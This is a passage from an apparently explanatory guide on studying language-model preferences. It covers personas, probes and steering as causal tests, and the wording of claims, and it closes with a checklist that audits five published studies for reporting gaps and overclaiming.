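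The model may also be answering as a character would. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) traces this idea to Andreas, who argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the people who wrote their training text, and that a prompt selects one of them. The choice of character can make a large difference to a ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various US politicians, its rankings as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its rankings as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its rankings as Donald Trump.

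A model still plays a character when the prompt doesn't describe one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the helpful assistant as a persona that the model adopts by default. When Gemma 2 27B was told to act as a judge, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. After the researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to be the gavel and the scale of justice.

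The way to tell a model's preferences from those of a character it plays is to repeat the study under several very different personas. A ranking that stays the same under all of them is a better candidate for the model's own preference, and one that reverses is better described as the character's. Personas that would make the model's default choice anyway don't help. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what six models did as story characters with what they did at the same point without the persona. At about three quarters of the 3,846 decision points, the persona would have accepted the model's default choice, so only the remaining quarter could show whether the persona or the default prevailed.

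The evidence on whether preferences persist across personas is mixed. Slama and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models' values stayed stable under diverse personas. The politicians' rankings clearly did not stay stable. A preference that appears only under the default persona may still matter a lot, because most users interact with that persona, but the report should attribute such a preference to the default assistant.

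### Repeating common judgements or switching between orderings

A model's rankings may also reflect those in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings become more similar to each other as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. To test this, researchers can ask the model which city most people would choose and compare those answers with the model's own choices. If the two always match, there is little reason to think the model has a separate preference. Stable differences between them would be evidence that it does.

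A judgement that a model learned from training text can still be a preference, since people also acquire tastes from what they read and hear. But it counts as one only if the model is disposed to act on it, not just repeat it when asked.

The last rival is that the model switches between several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose. Researchers can test this by asking about three cities, in all three pairs, within one reply. Take the earlier example of a model that, in separate requests, picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Its replies would differ as follows, leaving aside random errors:

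- If the model draws one of the orderings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B for each reply, those are the only three orders that will appear, each in a third of the replies.
- If it decides each pair independently, a third of the replies will contain a cycle.
- If it decides pair by pair but avoids contradicting its earlier answers, there will be no cycles, but about 26 per cent of the replies will give one of the other three possible orders.

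The third case matters because a model has access to what it has already written in a reply, so an absence of cycles within that reply is weak evidence of an ordering. If the model had a single lasting preference, one order would be the most common across fresh requests and would remain so in later waves.

### The strongest case for a latent preference

The best argument that models have latent preferences draws on several results from Mazeika and colleagues, besides the coherence of the forced choices. Larger models valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average value of its outcomes. The value they placed on intermediate situations also depended more on where those situations were likely to lead. This pattern broke down when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic, for example by stating that hard work reduces the chance of promotion.

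When asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models also named the option with the highest fitted strength more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's ranking stayed similar across seven languages, several labelling schemes and prompts full of unrelated programming material.

A habit of answering "A" could not explain all these results, but a well-organised understanding of what people consider good could explain most of them. A model can work out that a 50% chance of $100 is worth less than a certain $100 without wanting anything itself.

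Mazeika and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from them:

predicted strength = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, w · h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a constant. The probes predicted each outcome's average strength and variance from the activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as strengths fitted directly to the choices.

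This result is substantial because it shows that some information about how an outcome will fare in comparisons is already present when the model reads that outcome alone. The model therefore doesn't build every choice entirely from the layout of the pair. Mazeika and colleagues call the result direct evidence of utility representations.

### From decoding to a causal role

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the fitted strengths, but not that the model uses this information to choose. If the model usually picks famous cities, a probe trained on the strengths may have learned only to detect fame. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choices change. Mazeika and colleagues left such interventions to future work.

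Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open-weight models choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000, and trained probes to predict the fitted strengths. The probes were more accurate than similar ones trained on the output of a separate text-encoding program, so the wording of a task didn't account for all of their accuracy. The researchers then used the probe's weights as a direction for steering, which meant adding a small amount of it to the activations for one task and subtracting the same amount from those for the other.

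| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and fitted strengths, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Effect of steering | Chose the boosted task in about 99% of answers | No comparable effect with the methods tried |

The probe was more accurate on Qwen, but steering worked only on Gemma. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether what it decodes plays a causal role, although a different way of steering Qwen might have worked. Within Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. Rios-Sialer and colleagues designed their steering tests to check for the same mismatch in preferences about time.

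*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap in a study of conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the two kinds of case scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of control, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. One setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3 per cent of its outputs were repetition loops, so researchers should read the steered replies before trusting a score.

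*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) combines three interventions that would suit a preference study:

- adding the direction, to see whether it can change choices
- removing it from the activations, to see whether the usual choices depend on it
- adding a random direction of the same size, to see whether any disturbance would do the same

Random directions had no effect on Gemma's choices, which makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the result of Gilg and colleagues.

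A direction can causally affect a model's output without representing a value. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) decoded and steered models' tendency to write "men and women" or "women and men". That tendency is a preference in the sense that the model favours one phrase, but it looks like a regularity of written language.

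Gilg and colleagues have better evidence that their direction tracks an evaluation, because the probe's scores changed when they changed the persona but kept the tasks the same. With the default assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones. With an "evil" persona, it scored them 1.15 points above, while the text-encoder probe's scores didn't reverse. The result has limited generality, because the clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of a prepared reply.

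The reversal is also evidence against a fixed ranking. Gemma seems to use a similar direction under several personas, but which tasks score highly depends on the persona. This supports the idea that Gemma has an internal process for evaluating options, but makes it doubtful that the default ranking belongs to the model regardless of the character it plays. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

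### Preference as a description of choices

Researchers can reply that they never meant to claim anything about what happens inside the model. Economists often use "preference" for whatever ordering summarises a person's choices, without saying what produces those choices. Chawla and colleagues, for example, use the word this way.

The mathematics supports the reply. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether one order of seven moral principles fits a model's judgements, and notes that any such order can be written as a utility function. This only requires giving each higher-ranked item a higher number. The model told to choose alphabetically therefore has a utility function too, in which Lisbon's number is higher than Oslo's. Saying that a model "has a utility function" in this sense just means that its choices fit an order.

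*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sets out several conditions that should hold before anyone reads a model's token probabilities as stable revealed preferences, even in the descriptive sense. The model's reply should be one of the options on offer, two labels for the same option should be equally likely, and adding an option shouldn't change the relative odds of the others. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that random utility models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry, don't separate a weak preference from no preference. A person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may weakly prefer A, or may have no preference and be reacting to wording or order.

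When those conditions are met, the descriptive usage is acceptable and is enough for anyone who only wants to predict choices under similar prompts. It is a problem when a paper defines preference as a description in its methods but treats it as a motive in its conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues define coherent preferences by completeness and transitivity, but conclude that their findings suggest "the emergence of genuine internal utilities". The probe results give that phrase some support, but without an intervention they can't show that those utilities drive the choices.

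### Sentences to use and sentences to avoid

The table gives wording for the city study, assuming the study passed the checks for each kind of evidence. "The model" means the named snapshot with its recorded settings.

| Evidence | Supported | Overreaching |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | "The model chose Lisbon over Oslo in 18 of 20 replies to this prompt." | "The model likes Lisbon." |
| Agreement across repeats and orders | "Its choices between these 25 cities rarely depended on option order." | "The model has stable tastes in travel." |
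| Held-out prediction | "The choices fit a single ranking, which predicted 85 per cent of held-out pairs." | "The model contains a ranking of cities." |
| Agreement across formats | "Choices, prices and tasks gave similar rankings." | "These are the model's true preferences." |
| Transfer to behaviour | "The ranking predicted which travel guides the model chose to write in separate conversations." | "The model pursues its own goals." |
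| Decoding | "A linear probe recovered the fitted strengths from the activations." | "The model consults these strengths when it chooses." |
| Steering with controls | "Adding this direction changed the choices, and random directions of the same size did not." | "We have located the model's values." |
| Steering, plus stability across personas, wordings and waves | "The evidence supports a lasting disposition that contributes to the model's choices between cities." | "The model wants to go to Lisbon." |

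If steering fails, as it did on Qwen, researchers can conclude only that the method found no direction that controls the choices. The model may still have preferences.

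## Checking published studies against the requirements

Whether a published conclusion is justified depends partly on records that the paper may leave out, so a reviewer has to look for them. The table applies eight questions to five studies, using the papers but not their linked archives, separate supplements or registrations. "Not in paper" means that the paper doesn't give the item. "Not checked" means that the answer would have to come from an appendix or archive.

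| Question | Mazeika and colleagues | Jee and Shaw | Slama and colleagues | Zhou and Ackerman | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model identifier | Product names; versions not checked | Product names; versions not checked | Withheld | Undated gateway names | Undated gateway names |
| Provider route | Not checked | API; host not in paper | Two unnamed providers | OpenRouter; host not in paper | OpenRouter; host not in paper |
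| Settings and dates | Temperature mostly 1; dates not checked | Temperature 0; dates not in paper | Temperature 1; dates not in paper | Temperature 0 for choices, 1 for writing; dates not in paper | Temperature 1; run began 12 August 2026 |
| Raw responses available | Code and data released; contents not checked | GitHub and Zenodo links; contents not checked | No link found | No link found | All kept; no link found |
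| Missing answers reported | Not checked | Not in paper | Valid share after retries; refusals analysed separately | Rule given, number not in paper | By type, model and instrument |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Not checked | Pass marks for three checks | Main analyses preregistered; no link found | None mentioned | Rules and predictions in own repository |
| Held-out test | Pairs | Pairs | No held-out choices; other formats and behaviours | Pairs, then writing tasks | None |
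| Conclusion within the evidence | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |

### Unnamed models and unknown hosts

Slama and colleagues don't name their five models, saying that the paper's contribution is methodological, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to a model they use. They also don't list the 72 entities they asked about, and the published prompts have "[entity]" in place of the real term, so readers can't rate the entities for fame and check whether that explains the rankings. The paper still supports the more general finding that some frontier models gave advice that matched their rankings, while their performance on tasks depended little or not at all on those rankings.

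The paper also gives no dates for the preference questions or the behavioural tests. If a provider updated a model between the two, the two sets of answers came from different releases. An update would normally weaken a correlation, so it can't easily explain the strong correlations for donation advice, but it could have contributed to the null results.

Comparisons between the two providers' models are unreliable for another reason. The researchers told one provider's models to begin their replies with a statement of compliance, but wrote that statement into the other models' replies themselves. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between entities within one model, because each model received the same treatment for every entity.

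Zhou and Ackerman, like Hung, identify their models by gateway names, such as `deepseek/deepseek-v3.2` and `deepseek-v4-pro`. These are more specific than most product names, but they don't show which company ran the model or at what numerical precision. This matters little for Hung's main result, because the 11,528 calls took 102 minutes and the script asked every question once before repeating any. Switching between hosts would mostly have added noise between repeats, which the analysis separates from the effect of the instrument.

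The missing host information matters more for Hung's comparison of Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3 70B, which another developer built from the same base weights. The two models' preference profiles correlated at only 0.05. Hung reasons that any difference must come from the later training, but the gateway may have sent requests for the two models to hosts that stored the weights at different precisions. Hung already considers the inference weak because so many of Hermes's replies were unusable.

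In the writing competition, noise from changing hosts could have hidden a small effect of preferences. It can't account for the whole null result, because direct requests for effort went through the same gateway and clearly improved the work.

In the other two studies, the broad findings depend less on the exact model version than the figures for single models do. Jee and Shaw found the same lean towards critics' films in eight models from four developers, so the finding would hardly change if one alias pointed to a different version. The 87.8 per cent win rate for GPT-5.4, however, depends on the version tested. Mazeika and colleagues report a trend across 23 models, but they also report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reviewer would need to know which GPT-4o snapshot they tested before repeating that figure.

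Reviewers should take settings from the original study, because later descriptions of it can conflict. Zhou and Ackerman say that temperature 0 matches the protocol of Mazeika and colleagues, but Hung says that temperature 1 matches the source papers, which include the study by Mazeika and colleagues.

### Archives and missing answers

Hung saved every reply with its finish reason, token counts, response time and cost, and states that readers can recompute every number from the raw text. The paper describes the repository but appears not to link to it. Readers have to trust the scoring until they can get the saved replies, though this doesn't make the results less likely to be true. They can still check the total number of calls. The five instruments account for 11,400 calls and an open-ended interview for 128, which adds up to 11,528. Eight models with 1,441 calls each give the same total.

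Jee and Shaw link to code and data on GitHub and to supplementary materials on Zenodo, an archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. A reviewer should check whether the files contain complete replies or only the extracted letters, because the paper doesn't count invalid answers.

That gap weakens comparisons between models, since some may have refused more often than others. It threatens the main finding less. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the narrowest majority, choosing the critics' film over the commercial one 65.6 per cent of the time. That majority would disappear only if about 24 per cent of all replies were missing and all the missing replies had favoured the commercial film.

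A high share of valid answers can also mislead. Slama and colleagues report at least 93.3 per cent valid answers for every model and task in their main runs, but they added the statement of compliance and allowed up to 100 attempts per question. Without the statement, Model D refused the donation questions about 1.3 million times, or roughly 85 times for each of the 15,336 questions. The main rankings therefore describe answers the researchers obtained with the statement and repeated attempts, but this doesn't affect the separate refusal analysis.

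Zhou and Ackerman count each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. If a model picks one option in six of ten replies and refuses in the other four, that option gets 80 per cent of the vote. The rule never changes which option wins, so it should have little effect on the order of the ranking. But it can shrink the gaps between fitted strengths, which weakens the test of whether wider gaps produced better writing. Zhou and Ackerman also removed refusals from the harmful-outcome condition without saying how many there were, so that result covers only work the models agreed to do.

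Excluding whole models can have a larger effect than excluding replies. When Mazeika and colleagues studied how models value delayed payments, their main analysis excluded any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. The result can describe the remaining models but can't show that models in general are consistent about time. This exclusion doesn't affect their separate analysis of 500 outcomes.

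### What the researchers fixed in advance

Slama and colleagues label their main analyses as preregistered, and they also registered how they would describe the result. They would report no evidence that the effect generalises if fewer than two models performed better for preferred entities, weak evidence if two did, moderate evidence if three did, and strong evidence if four or more did. They found the effect in two models and so reported weak evidence.

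The label describes how widespread the effect is and does not indicate how likely it is to be due to chance. If preferences had no effect and the five tests were independent, two or more of them would reach the registered threshold on one set of questions only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

Their refusal analysis is weaker evidence because the team had already noticed, in an early version of the experiments, that refusals seemed to follow preferences. The paper doesn't make clear whether the published refusal data come from that version or a later run. The relationship appeared strongly in all five models, so it is probably not due to luck, but readers should treat it as a discovery rather than a confirmed prediction. The paper also doesn't appear to link to the registration, which a reviewer would need in order to confirm what the plan contained.

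Jee and Shaw set pass marks in advance only for the repeat, run and wording checks. They set none for the cycle count or the held-out test, so they had no agreed standard for "strong" when they described the choices as having "strong global coherence". This does not affect the measured accuracies.

Hung committed four analysis rules to the study's own repository and recorded four predictions, each with a result that would count against it. Hung acknowledges that this is not a public preregistration. The paper also reports a failed prediction, an unanswered research question and two planned instruments that were never run. A reviewer can use such a list to judge whether the published results were selected for being favourable.

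Zhou and Ackerman do not mention registration. For a null result, the main worry is that the researchers kept only the tasks on which preferences had no effect. This is less likely because an appendix reports further checks on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and image generation, none of which showed a reliable advantage for preferred outcomes. Without limits set in advance, though, readers have to decide how small an effect would still matter.

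### Comparing the conclusions with the tables

Readers can find some errors without an archive. Jee and Shaw write that three of the four smaller models significantly favoured films on both lists over films on the critics' list alone, but their table marks only two of those results as significant, for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2.

The same table lists a win rate of 41.2 per cent for Mistral Large 3 as non-significant. If the comparisons were spread evenly, about 3,200 of the 20,000 would have paired a film from one of those two groups with a film from the other, and 41.2 per cent would be about ten standard errors below an even split. The test was presumably one-sided, checking only for a preference for films on both lists. These problems affect the comparison between the two acclaimed groups but not the preference for critics' films over commercial ones.

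Their regression treats 1,600 film scores as separate observations, although they come from 200 films, each scored by eight models that often agree. In the worst case, with eight identical scores per film, the standard errors should be √8, or about 2.8, times as large. The next table shows the effect on two coefficients. Each is relative to films on both lists and adjusted for era, IMDb votes and IMDb ratings.

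| Group of films | Coefficient | Published standard error | Worst-case standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' list only | +0.554 | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| Commercial list only | −0.150 | 0.060 | 0.17 |

The advantage for films on the critics' list alone would still be significant. The small remaining penalty for commercial films would not.

Slama and colleagues' description of their alphabetical control contains a smaller discrepancy. They say the control used 36 entities, which make 630 pairs, but an appendix gives 2,556 pairs, the number for 72 entities. Either number of pairs would be enough to show that the models can alphabetise.

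A reviewer should then compare each paper's strongest claim with the kind of evidence behind it. Mazeika and colleagues state that "value systems have already emerged in AIs", which claims more than coherent choices and successful probes show. Zhou and Ackerman write that the elicited preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". Their data justify the paper's more careful statement that coherent choices shouldn't be taken as evidence of incentives.

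Jee and Shaw say they make no claim about dispositions inside the models, but they extend their conclusion from films to "cultural objects". Hung concludes that one instrument's results do little to predict another's, which is true of instruments from different families but not of instruments from the same family. Slama and colleagues call their rankings value judgements, but they are otherwise careful and state that they didn't test for hidden agendas or strategic concealment.

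Neither Hung nor Slama and colleagues tested their rankings on held-out choices. This does not undermine their conclusions, because neither paper claims that a ranking predicts choices between new pairs, but it does limit how others can use the rankings.

### A one-hour review

Start with the paper and leave the archive until last, because unfamiliar files can easily take up the whole hour.

1. **Five minutes:** Copy out the strongest sentence in the abstract and in the conclusion. Decide whether each is about answers, agreement, prediction or a latent preference.
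2. **Ten minutes:** Find the model identifiers, host, settings and dates. If they are missing, don't rely on the figures for any single model.
3. **Ten minutes:** Multiply out the options, orders, repeats and models, and compare the result with the reported totals. Work out whether the main finding would survive if every missing answer had gone the other way.
4. **Ten minutes:** Find out what the researchers held out, whether the fitting or pair selection had access to it, and how well a simple rule would have done.
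5. **Ten minutes:** Compare the dated plan with the paper. Look for changes to the main score, new exclusions and planned analyses that have disappeared.
6. **Fifteen minutes:** Open the archive, read 20 raw replies from the condition that matters most, and recompute one headline number. If there is no archive, check the paper's statements about significance against its own tables.
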